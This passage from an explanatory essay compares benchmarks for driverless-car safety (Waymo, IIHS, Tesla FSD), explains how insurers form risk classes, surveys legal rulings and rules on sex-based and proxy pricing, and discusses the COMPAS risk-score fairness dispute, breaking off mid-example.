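A stricter rule, such as counting only crashes in which a vehicle was towed, would have caused a different problem. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed, and 159 after which the other vehicle was. Damage cannot explain the difference, because the automated car was more often the one hit while stationary. Fleet owners tow any car that cannot start driving itself again, however little damage it has.

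The IIHS and Waymo figures for injury crashes are close, at 81% and 82%, but the two analyses give different impressions of individual cities.

| | IIHS: crashes reportable to police, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

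Austin's figure in the IIHS study comes from a small sample, so it is weak evidence. The San Francisco results are harder to explain, because the cars are estimated to be 35% safer in one analysis and 90% safer in the other. The two analyses count different crashes over different years, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most, which raises the benchmark if those streets are busier than average. Any of these differences might explain the gap.

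Empty cars complicate both analyses, because a driverless car on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Among driverless crashes serious enough to compare with police records, Jang found that 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes. But about half of the driverless cars were empty, and when someone was inside, 44% of crashes caused an injury. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys are also 82% less frequent than the benchmark. This is a good response, but it does not show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

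### When a different class gives the same verdict

Waymo's advantage over the average human driver could come partly from its newer cars, which have features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this with liability claims, which other people make when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars drew nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury.

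According to Waymo (2024), its driverless cars had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers in the same areas. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

The verdict hardly changed because the two groups of human drivers have claim rates much closer to each other's than to Waymo's. If Waymo's rate of property claims is 12% of the rate for all drivers and 14% of the rate for drivers of newer cars, then the rate for drivers of newer cars is about 14% lower than the rate for all drivers. For injury claims the difference is about 20%. To remove Waymo's advantage in property claims, a critic would need to find a group of drivers whose claim rate is 88% below average.

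This is good evidence that vehicle age does not explain the result. But the study recorded only two injury claims, and Waymo took part in the research. Liability claims also leave out most crashes in which another driver was at fault, so a car that other drivers often hit could do well on this measure and less well on a count of all crashes.

An earlier paper, Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, who might seem a closer match for robotaxis. The Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles. Waymo's early driverless cars had 14.1, or 9% fewer, while Cruise's had around 60. Waymo had driven only about a million miles at the time, so its rate was based on 14 crashes, and one or two more would have eliminated the difference. Waymo would like to see comparisons with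 taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but says no public data cover their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

### Tesla's tenfold claim

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can steer, brake and accelerate but requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, described a car using FSD as ten times safer. Reuters (2026) examined the calculation the following May. Tesla had counted crashes of its own cars in which airbags deployed, but the benchmark for human drivers included crashes in which a tow truck removed a vehicle. Many crashes that leave a car needing a tow are too mild to set off an airbag, so the benchmark covered a broader range of crashes.

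Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the comparison for Reuters, counting only airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using the company's driver-assistance systems travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, instead of ten times.

The comparison had other faults, so Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer than a human driver. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas federal rules require companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. The tenfold figure also included Autopilot, an older Tesla system meant for highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla removed Autopilot from the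 calculation in November 2025 and lowered its claim to seven times. A year later the claim had risen to nine times, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026).

Tesla says it chose the tow-away data because those crashes were the closest in severity to the major collisions its cars record. It had considered a federal database of all police-reported crashes, about 72% of which caused only property damage, and another that covers only fatal crashes. It also noted that many human crashes never reach the police, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. Tesla is right about unreported crashes, but its argument about severity is weak. As Reuters pointed out, the federal data included crashes with airbag deployments, so Tesla did not need a substitute.

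Tesla's stronger defence is that it also compares Teslas using FSD with Teslas that people are driving themselves, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid comparison. The same sensors record crashes in both groups, which removes the mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by whether a vehicle was towed. The two groups also differ much less in vehicle age.

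FSD's advantage looks much smaller when it is compared with people driving Teslas. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used Tesla's figures of 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD on and 5 million for people driving Teslas with active safety features. The US average on the same basis was 1.5 million. FSD therefore looks 5.9 times better than the average vehicle, but only 1.8 times better than a Tesla with a person driving. Koopman does not trust the 1.8 figure either. Drivers decide when to use FSD, and they probably use it more on easy roads. There are also reports that it switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. The same kind of confounding occurs when doctors choose which patients will have an AI's advice. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might show FSD to be safer or more dangerous, and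 that Tesla's report could not be used to determine which.

Goodall's study of Autopilot shows how much the mix of roads can affect such a comparison. In Tesla's reports from 2018 to 2021, cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas with only active safety features on. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30% of the other miles. If those fast roads are treated as freeways and cars crash 2.01 times as often per mile elsewhere, the mix of roads alone would make Autopilot's rate 37% lower. With a freeway rate of 1, the expected rates are 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07 for Autopilot and 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71 for the other cars. When Goodall adjusted for the mix of roads, Autopilot's advantage fell from 43% to 10%.

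Goodall also estimated that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise the company's reported crash rates by 11%, since its customers include fewer of the drivers most likely to crash. Goodall could not compare Teslas directly with the general public because Tesla had not clearly defined which crashes it counted. The adjustment for roads relied on only 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, so the 10% is approximate.

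The mix of roads can also make Tesla's figures look worse. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. If FSD crashes about three times as often per mile off the highway as on it, which is the ratio Tesla's US averages imply for human drivers, this change would raise its overall crash rate by about 7% even if the system had not become any worse.

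Tesla also operates a small number of robotaxis, and a mismatched benchmark may have made them look worse. In February 2026, after five more crashes, Fortune (2026) reported that human drivers were four times safer than these cars by Tesla's own metrics. Reports of robotaxi crashes include low-speed impacts that a human driver might never report. One car hit an SUV at 2 miles per hour, although Tesla later added that someone had gone to hospital. Without a filter like the one in the IIHS study, it is hard to know how much of the fourfold difference is real.

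Regulators have done little about the statistics themselves. When Reuters asked about them, NHTSA referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment and had brought no enforcement action against Tesla. NHTSA had four open investigations into FSD and Autopilot, including one into cars that ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims and requested an answer by July 6. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) also urged the agency to make companies disclose how many miles their vehicles drive. NHTSA had described its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. In July IIHS also raised the lack of mileage data. It had been unable to calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo, which publishes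 its mileage voluntarily.

### Average, attentive or careful

Even an accurate benchmark for all drivers leaves open whether a driverless car should have to beat the average driver or a better one. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) describes a collision in January 2026 that brought out this disagreement. A Waymo car was passing an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. There were double-parked cars and a crossing guard. A child ran into the street from behind a parked SUV, and the car slowed but hit the child, who had minor injuries and walked away. Waymo argued that the incident showed the safety benefit of its system. Its defenders said a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

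An invented example shows how that could be true and still leave room for criticism. Suppose a child appears 10 metres ahead of a car near a school, and every car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driverless car going 25 miles per hour reacts in 0.3 seconds and hits the child at about 13 miles per hour. An attentive person driving at the same speed takes one second to react and hits the child at 25. But a more careful person, who had already slowed to 15 miles per hour because of the school, would stop just short of the child, even with the same one-second reaction.

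The argument for using the average driver is that driverless cars will replace miles driven by real people, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo calls this a comparison with the status quo, and it is the right one for estimating whether the cars reduce crashes overall. The best data are also available for this comparison. In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks*, Goodall cites an argument by Sparrow and Howard that automated vehicles should be compulsory once they are safer than the average driver. But Goodall considers the average too low a standard for allowing a car on the road. A car that only matches it is, statistically, "somewhere between drunk and sober", and people may not legally drive in that condition.

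The attentive driver is a more demanding standard. Waymo models a driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger, and tests whether its system avoids collisions as well as that driver would. It cannot turn the model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Goodall estimated a crash rate for similar driving from recordings of volunteer drivers. Driving that was sober, rested, attentive and cautious made up 18.7% of the sample but 12.3% of the crashes, which implies a crash rate about a third below average.

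Most of that difference came from attention. There were 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles for all driving, 2,010 for sober driving and 1,350 for attentive driving. These rates include minor bumps, and alcohol probably matters more in fatal crashes. The lowest rate was 673, for people with a child in the rear seat. A parent deciding whether to send a child in a robotaxi might reasonably choose that group as the benchmark.

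If the reduction of a third also applied to the crashes in the later studies, comparing Waymo with an attentive and cautious driver instead of the average one would lower its advantage in injury crashes only slightly, from 82% to about 73%. The 35% advantage that IIHS found in San Francisco would almost disappear, falling to about 3%.

Koopman argues for comparison with a "careful and competent" driver, a phrase also found in British law. Such a driver adjusts to the situation, so the Santa Monica case should be judged by whether the car was already going slowly enough when the child appeared. We expect this of people who drive for a living, and we would judge a bus driver who hit a pupil outside a school more harshly than an ordinary motorist who did the same. Robotaxis carry paying passengers, so it is natural to compare them with professional drivers.

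The main objection is that careful driving is hard to define in advance. Two good bus drivers may pass the same school at different speeds, and after any collision a critic can say that the car should have been slower. Changing Lanes treats this as a serious problem but argues that it has little force in the Santa Monica case, where the warning signs were obvious before the child ran out. Another worry is that each explanation a company gives after a crash could become a rule that creates legal liability, until companies avoid busy streets altogether. Changing Lanes suggests that regulators could reduce this risk by stating in advance that a bad outcome does not by itself prove fault.

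A higher standard can also lead to more deaths and injuries if it delays the introduction of driverless cars. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until they met a stricter standard, and people had driven those miles instead, most of those crashes would presumably have happened. Waymo also cites the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found through modelling that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

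Changing Lanes calls this the hardest objection to dismiss, but replies that it would justify allowing any car that beat the average, however badly it behaved around children. Many people would not accept that. Goodall describes a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, China, in which half would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028, or 86% fewer, from automated vehicles. In a separate survey of 504 people, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver. Most people may therefore think that a car that is merely better than average drives worse than they do.

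The argument from delay is a strong reason not to ban driverless cars until they drive like careful professionals, but a much weaker reason not to require particular kinds of caution. Changing Lanes proposes firm rules for places where the danger is predictable, such as school zones during school hours. Cars could follow such rules while continuing to replace worse drivers elsewhere. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have had about 93 injury crashes with pedestrians over the miles its cars have driven, and the cars had seven. The reduction is large, but the comparison does not show whether a careful driver would have avoided those seven as well.

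## How insurers sort people into risk classes

Insurers base each customer's price on the losses of similar people. They group customers into risk classes and charge the members of each class according to their shared expected loss. A risk class is therefore a reference class used to set prices, and a customer who fits several possible classes could face a different price depending on which one the insurer uses.

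### How a risk class sets a price

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers and knows their ages and where they live. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the insurer has no expenses, makes no profit and predicts each group's claims correctly.

| Group | Drivers | Expected claims per driver | Premium if priced by age | Premium if priced by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, city | 100 | £1,400 | £1,000 | £800 |
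| Young, country | 100 | £600 | £1,000 | £400 |
| Older, city | 300 | £600 | £450 | £800 |
| Older, country | 500 | £360 | £450 | £400 |

The 200 young drivers will claim £200,000 between them, so a price list based on age charges them £1,000 each. Both price lists bring in £560,000, which is what the insurer will pay out. But a young driver in the country pays £1,000 under the age-based list and £400 under the other.

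If the insurer used both features, she would pay £600. The insurer could also divide the 100 young country drivers further by mileage, occupation or engine size. Each division would change what she pays and still balance the books, as would a single price of £560 for everyone, so balancing the books doesn't make £600 her true price.

### Actuarial fairness and adverse selection

A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the expected loss of the person who pays it. Insurers can estimate that loss only from the claims of a class the person belongs to, so in practice the standard is that each class's premiums must cover that class's claims. Both price lists meet this standard for the classes they use.

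The moral argument for actuarial fairness is that people should pay for their own risk and not for other people's. Denton reports in *Insurance premiums under fire following ECJ ruling on sex* that the European insurers' federation, defending premiums that differ by sex, called equal treatment of people in comparable situations a core principle of risk assessment. Prices that follow risk can also encourage caution. Higher premiums for powerful cars give drivers a reason to buy less powerful ones, but drivers cannot change their age to lower their premiums.

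Competition also pushes insurers towards finer classes, whatever they think is fair. If the insurer charges everyone £560 and a rival prices by age, older drivers can save £110 by moving to the rival. If all 800 leave, the insurer will collect £112,000 from the young drivers and pay out £200,000, so it will have to raise its price or copy the rival. A third company could then use area as well as age and win the older country drivers by charging them £360. This is a form of adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave a pool that overcharges them and the remaining customers cost more to insure.

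The argument is weaker when a law stops every insurer from using a feature. No rival can then offer the older drivers a lower price because of their age, so they can leave the pool only by buying less insurance or none. Many countries limit this by requiring car owners to have liability insurance. *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) cites several researchers who think the danger of adverse selection is exaggerated.

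In Germany, some people can choose between public and private health insurance. Huang and Salm (2018), in *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection*, found that after a ban on sex-based premiums, women became more likely, relative to men, to switch from public to private insurance. Women have higher health costs on average, so private insurers lost some of their advantage in attracting cheaper customers. The ban did not change the difference between men's and women's rates of switching back to public insurance.

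### Credibility weighting

Actuaries, who calculate risks and prices for insurers, handle the trade-off between narrow and broad classes by credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × class average, with Z = n/(n + k).

Here n is the insurer's amount of experience with this customer, such as the number of cars times the number of years. The constant k is the variance that chance produces in one customer's results over one unit of experience, divided by the variance of the true rates among customers in the class. If chance matters a lot and the customers are much alike, k is large and the estimate stays near the class average.

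Suppose a taxi firm with 25 cars has 10 claims in its first year, or 0.40 per car, while taxi firms in general average 0.15. If the variance due to chance is 0.15 and the variance between firms is 0.0015, then k = 0.15/0.0015 = 100 and Z = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2. The estimate is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.20 claims per car. If the firm's rate stays at 0.40 for 16 years, n reaches 400, Z rises to 0.8 and the estimate becomes 0.35.

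Someone still has to choose the class whose average goes into the formula. If the insurer groups the firm with city-centre taxi firms, which average 0.25 claims per car, and k stays the same, the estimate after one year is 0.28 instead of 0.20. After 16 years the two estimates are 0.37 and 0.35, so the choice matters much less. But a new customer has no record, so Z is zero and the price depends entirely on the class. The choice also affects k, because k depends on how much the members of the class differ from one another.

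### Insuring driverless cars in a new city

In a June 2026 paper, Jang applies credibility-weighted pricing to liability insurance for driverless cars. The data cover 648 crashes of Waymo cars in four cities over about 116 million miles, an average of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

| City | Crashes per million miles | Z | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
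| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's crash rate is 45% higher than San Francisco's, but the method's estimates for the two cities are almost the same because Waymo had driven only about 7 million miles in Austin. Phoenix has by far the best record, and the method raises its estimate by half because the other three cities have higher crash rates.

A city that Waymo has not yet entered has no record, so Jang's model relies most on data from the cities closest to it on a learned similarity metric. For Boston, the model mainly uses data from San Francisco, and for Denver it uses data from Austin and Phoenix. When Jang tried to predict each of the four cities from the other three, the model with this metric did no better than simpler models.

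The model predicts 1.18 crashes per million miles in Boston, 0.98 in Denver and 0.68 in Miami, although no city in the data has a rate below 2.90. The predictions are probably this low because the formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the car's software version. The version behind about 99% of the recorded crashes multiplies the predicted rate by about six. Including it would raise the Boston estimate to about 7, close to San Francisco's rate. An insurer that used the published forecasts would price the risk of a typical software version in the model instead of the one that Waymo's cars mostly run.

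Jang also warns that these counts include all reported crashes, whoever was at fault. An insurer would therefore need claims data before it could set a price. In the earlier study with Swiss Re, Waymo's rate of liability claims was about 0.43 per million miles. A car that drives differently after a software update may also no longer belong in the same risk class as before.

### Women's pensions in Los Angeles

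The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid equal monthly pensions to men and women of the same age, salary and length of service. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, so the department made its 2,000 female employees contribute 14.84% more than its 10,000 male employees. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the higher contributions violated the federal ban on sex discrimination in employment.

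Nobody disputed the statistics. The majority reasoned that the law protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. Those women took home less pay and would receive no compensation for it in retirement. The judges added that an employer could not pay people of different races differently, even if accurate tables showed differences in life expectancy by race.

The department replied that equal contributions would force men to subsidise women. If men and women earned the same on average, a single rate that raised the same total would have been about 2.5% higher than the men's rate and 11% lower than the women's. The majority answered that low risks subsidise high risks in any group. In figures from around 1950, a 20-year-old man could expect to live to 70.9 if he was married and 60.6 if he was divorced, yet employers commonly put married and unmarried workers in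 the same pension class. The judges wrote that "nothing more than habit" made one subsidy seem less fair than another. They added that the department charged men and women equally for death benefits, which by its own reasoning was unfair to women.

Chief Justice Warren Burger disagreed. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for a job, but it cannot know when she will die. Burger argued that using reliable statistics about women is therefore as close as the employer can come to treating her as an individual. He also argued that sex was the only constant, measurable factor that captured all the unknown reasons why women live longer.

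Burger was right that a pension plan has to rely on some group, but this does not show that the group should be women, since race is just as constant as sex. He set race aside because the relevant legal exemption covered only sex, which is an argument about the statute, not about risk.

Under the majority's ruling, employers could still give each worker an equal sum to buy a pension on the open market, where insurers charged women more. Five years later, in *Arizona v. Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) limited this option by ruling against an employer whose retirement plan offered women smaller monthly payments for the same contributions.

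### The Test-Achats ruling

A 2004 European Union directive required equal insurance premiums and benefits for men and women, but let member states exempt types of insurance for which accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged it. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the European Court of Justice ended the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012.

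The Council of the European Union had argued that men and women are not in comparable situations when their risks differ. The European Court of Justice held that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the rule. The directive's purpose was equal premiums, so men and women were comparable under it, and an exemption with no time limit worked against that purpose. Goodman would have recognised this way of deciding which similarities matter. But this test doesn't justify the purpose itself, and the lawmakers who wrote the exemption evidently did not want equal premiums in every case.

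Advocate General Kokott (2010), advising the court in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, accepted that insurers have to judge people in groups, but said that the law decides which groups they may form. For example, a health insurer would not be allowed to set premiums by skin colour, even though the risk of skin cancer varies with it. Kokott argued that life insurers used sex as a substitute for things such as occupation, diet and smoking, which are harder to record and check, and that neither convenience nor the prospect of higher premiums for some customers justified this.

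Kokott treated age differently from sex because age changes over a person's life. This argument has some force, since a young driver who pays extra now can expect to pay less later, while a woman who pays more for a pension because of her sex will never move into the cheaper class. But insurers also use age as a substitute for things that are harder to measure, such as experience and caution, so the objection to substitutes should apply to age too.

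### Reporting risk or deciding who shares losses

Insurers often defend their risk classes by saying that the classes only reflect differences in risk. On this view, if young drivers claim more, their higher premium follows from that fact, and a regulator who objects to it is objecting to a calculation. The opposing view is that creating a risk class means deciding who shares losses with whom.

In the example of the 1,000 drivers, young drivers claim £1,000 on average and country drivers claim £400. Neither average determines whether a young country driver should share losses with other young drivers or with other country drivers. The insurer's figures do limit the choice. Dividing customers by odd and even house numbers would reveal no real difference in risk, and an insurer that ignored age could lose its older drivers. But several sets of classes can be both accurate and profitable, and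 only a regulator can impose the same set on every company.

Better data will not settle how finely insurers should divide their customers, even if finer classes are always more accurate, as a defender of the reporting view might say. If an insurer could predict every loss perfectly, each customer would pay for her own crashes and insurance would be pointless. Insurance requires some sharing of losses, and accuracy cannot determine how much sharing people should want.

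Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, bring this debate to computer science. They connect actuarial fairness with calibration (roughly, that predicted rates match actual rates) and question whether calibration makes a system fair. The two price lists illustrate the difficulty, since each is correct for every class it uses. Fröhlich and Williamson also think machine learning researchers have neglected the question, long argued over by insurers, of whether people should pay for risks they are not responsible for.

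### What happened to prices

Before the Test-Achats ruling, a report for the Association of British Insurers, ABI (2010), forecast that a ban on gender-based pricing would raise car premiums by almost 25% for women under 25 and lower them by 10% for men of the same age. The first results fitted the forecast for women. Premiums for British women aged 17 to 19 rose by an average of 22.1%, or £231, in the first weeks of the ban, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing* (2013).

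The estimated effect of the ban on young women's premiums depends on whether the comparison is with young women a year earlier or with other drivers in the same year. Newcastle University (2016) cites an analysis by the price comparison site GoCompare of 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. Premiums fell by £146 overall, and only women aged 17 to 20 saw a rise, of just £9. If their premiums would otherwise have fallen by as much as everyone else's, the ban cost them about £155. The comparison with other drivers is better for estimating the ban's effect, although young women's premiums might have changed differently from other drivers' even without it.

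Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* reports that only three weeks after the ban began, a German newspaper summed up the new prices as "more expensive for all". Insurers may have added a margin at first because they did not know how their mix of customers would change.

Men still paid more than women on average after the ban. The motoring site WhichCar reports that British men had paid £27 a year more than women for car insurance before the ruling, and £101 more within five years. It attributes the change to insurers looking more closely at other details, such as a customer's job and vehicle. But the figures compare all men with all women, so they could also reflect changes in what people drove and how far.

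### Proxy discrimination

Proxy discrimination occurs when an insurer doesn't use a protected trait such as sex or race to set prices, but the prices still reflect that trait through other features. An example in Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011) shows how this can happen. Women cost an insurer £2,000 each and men £3,000, and 70% of the customers are men. The insurer breaks even if it charges everyone £2,700.

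Suppose that 80% of the men and 20% of the women have large engines, and that engine size has no effect on claims. Drivers with large engines will still cost the insurer more, because most of them are men. An insurer that ignores sex and prices by engine size will charge £2,903 for a large engine and £2,368 for a small one. Men will then pay about £321 more than women on average, so nearly a third of the original £1,000 gap will remain after the ban. A woman with a large engine will pay more than under the single price, because the insurer has put her in a class made up mostly of men.

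Guidelines from the European Commission (2011) allow insurers to use features correlated with sex if those features are risk factors in their own right. Engine size would fail that test in this example. In practice, a powerful engine may both raise the risk of a crash and indicate that the driver is a man, and the guidelines give no method for separating the two effects.

Aseervatham and colleagues tested such a method on about 36,000 contracts from a German car insurer in 2011, before the ban. Men aged 21 to 25 were paying €129 more than comparable women. They modelled the company's prices with and without sex, and found that leaving it out lowered the correlation between modelled and actual premiums only from 0.838 to 0.836. They took this as evidence that other features could easily replace sex. But men and women aged 26 to 65 had been paying roughly the same, so removing sex would have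 made little difference to most contracts even without any proxies.

Their stronger evidence comes from comparing the deletion of sex with a method devised by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. An analyst first estimates prices using every feature, including sex, so that the estimated effect of engine size doesn't include the effect of sex. The analyst then replaces each customer's sex with the average for all customers. In the Oxera example, this would return everyone's price to £2,700. In the German data, deleting sex gave almost the same prices as this method for middle-aged drivers, but different prices for the young and the old. The difference was largest for young women, and men aged 21 to 25 did drive much more powerful cars than women of that age (78 kilowatts on average, against 59).

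The same approach can remove the influence of race. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes a study of car insurance that found proxy discrimination against young members of one ethnic minority. The study proposed averaging protected traits out of the prices. *New research could deliver fairer insurance deals for customers*, from City St George's, describes later work by the same researchers, which found that a small proxy effect across all customers can hide a large one in a particular group. An insurer that reports only an overall figure could therefore miss the customers whom proxy discrimination affects most.

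The method predicts claims less accurately than a model that freely uses proxies for sex or race, so insurers in competition have a reason to avoid it. It also requires the insurer to know or estimate each customer's sex or race, and many customers may not want to give this information to a company that must not use it against them.

### American rules on insurers' algorithms

In the United States, the states do most insurance regulation, and their laws generally forbid rates that are "unfairly discriminatory", which has traditionally meant that price differences must reflect differences in expected costs. Regulators can apply this test only after someone has chosen the classes whose costs they will compare.

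Colorado went further in 2021 with a law on insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data, such as credit records and shopping habits. An insurer breaks the law if this use leads to disproportionately bad results for people of a particular race, sex or other protected group, beyond what the link with insurance losses can reasonably justify. The state's rules on how insurers must manage and test these systems have applied to life insurers since 2023 and to private car and health insurers since October 2025.

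In July 2024 New York's financial regulator told insurers to test whether their systems have a disproportionate effect on protected groups and, if so, to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Most other states have asked for less. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, issued a model bulletin telling insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI. About half the states had adopted it by late 2025. The bulletin states that existing insurance law applies to insurers' algorithms, but it does not ban any feature or set a numerical limit on differences between groups.

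Such tests can protect only groups that someone has thought to name. Barry and Charpentier argue in *Melting contestation* (2023) that protected groups become visible through public dispute, and that personalised pricing makes such disputes less likely. The women in Los Angeles could organise a lawsuit because the department's rule openly charged women more. When an insurer uses hundreds of features to set a driver's premium, she may never learn who else is in her group, or that they are all paying more than their neighbours.

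## What a risk score means for someone who belongs to many groups

American courts also sort people by risk, some with a commercial program called COMPAS. It rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and a judge may see the rating when deciding on bail or a sentence. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, denied this. Both sides looked at the same defendants, from Broward County in Florida, but sorted them into different reference classes.

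### Two ways to count mistakes

ProPublica counted how many of the defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, and how many of those who did reoffend had received a low score. It counted defendants as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Northpointe instead grouped defendants with similar scores and counted how many in each group reoffended. The table applies both methods to ProPublica's data.

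| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants: share who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| ProPublica's method: non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| ProPublica's method: reoffenders with a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Northpointe's method: people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
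| Northpointe's method: people with a low score who reoffended | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

ProPublica looked at defendants who did not reoffend and found that the Black defendants among them were almost twice as likely as the white ones to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe instead looked at defendants with such a score and found it about equally reliable for both groups.

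A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether he will reoffend, so only Northpointe's classes can help her predict whether he will. Nobody can tell who belongs in ProPublica's classes until two years later. But a man who was jailed because of a high score and never reoffended has good reason to ask how often this happens to people like him, and whether it happens as often to white defendants.

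The choice of records also mattered. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had built its two-year dataset incorrectly. ProPublica kept people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had reoffended, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects ProPublica's error rates, because each describes only reoffenders or only non-reoffenders, but it does affect Northpointe's figures. Suppose COMPAS gives medium or high scores to 35% of non-reoffenders and low scores to 35% of reoffenders, which is roughly its record for the two groups combined. Then 60% of defendants with medium or high scores reoffend if the overall rate is 45.1%, but only 51% do if it is 36.2%.

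### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

Correcting the data would not have ended the dispute, because no imperfect test can satisfy both sides when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose Northpointe redesigned COMPAS so that, in both groups, 60% of the people it flagged as medium or high risk reoffended and it missed 35% of reoffenders.

At the rates in the table, about 514 of every 1,000 Black defendants would reoffend, and COMPAS would flag 65% of them, or 334. If those 334 are 60% of everyone it flags, it must also flag 223 people who would not reoffend, or 46% of the 486 non-reoffenders. Of every 1,000 white defendants, about 394 would reoffend. With the same 65% and 60%, COMPAS would flag 256 of them and 171 people who would not reoffend, or 28% of the 606 non-reoffenders.

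In general, the share of non-reoffenders whom a test flags is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m),

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the test misses. If v and m are the same in two groups but p is not, this share has to differ, unless the test never flags anyone by mistake. Northpointe could have moved the inequality from one kind of error to another, for example by using a different threshold for each group, but could not have removed it.

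*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) credits the first proofs of such results to Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, to Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. The proofs do not show which class a court should care about. Many philosophers and lawyers have addressed that by defending a version of Northpointe's test.

### The claim that equal scores mean the same thing

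Their preferred standard is calibration within groups. Scores meet it if, in each named group, a score of r goes with the outcome in a fraction r of cases:

P(Y = 1 | score = r, group = g) = r, for every score r and every named group g.

If a score of 8 means a 0.8 probability of reoffending, then 80% of Black defendants and 80% of white defendants who score 8 should reoffend. A weaker version requires only that the two rates be equal, which suits a scale like COMPAS's, whose scores are not meant as probabilities.

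Defenders of calibration usually appeal to what a score means. The philosopher Brian Hedden writes that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman worries that if a high score means something different for Black people than for white people, nobody knows how much confidence to place in it. Some computer scientists add that judges would in that case have an incentive to consider race when reading a score. On this view, calibration lets a judge take every score at face value and compare any two defendants.

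### Emily's score of 8

Hu argues that calibration within groups cannot do this, because a person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, everyone in eight equally large groups has a score of 8, but the share of people who go on to have the outcome differs between the groups.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
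| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

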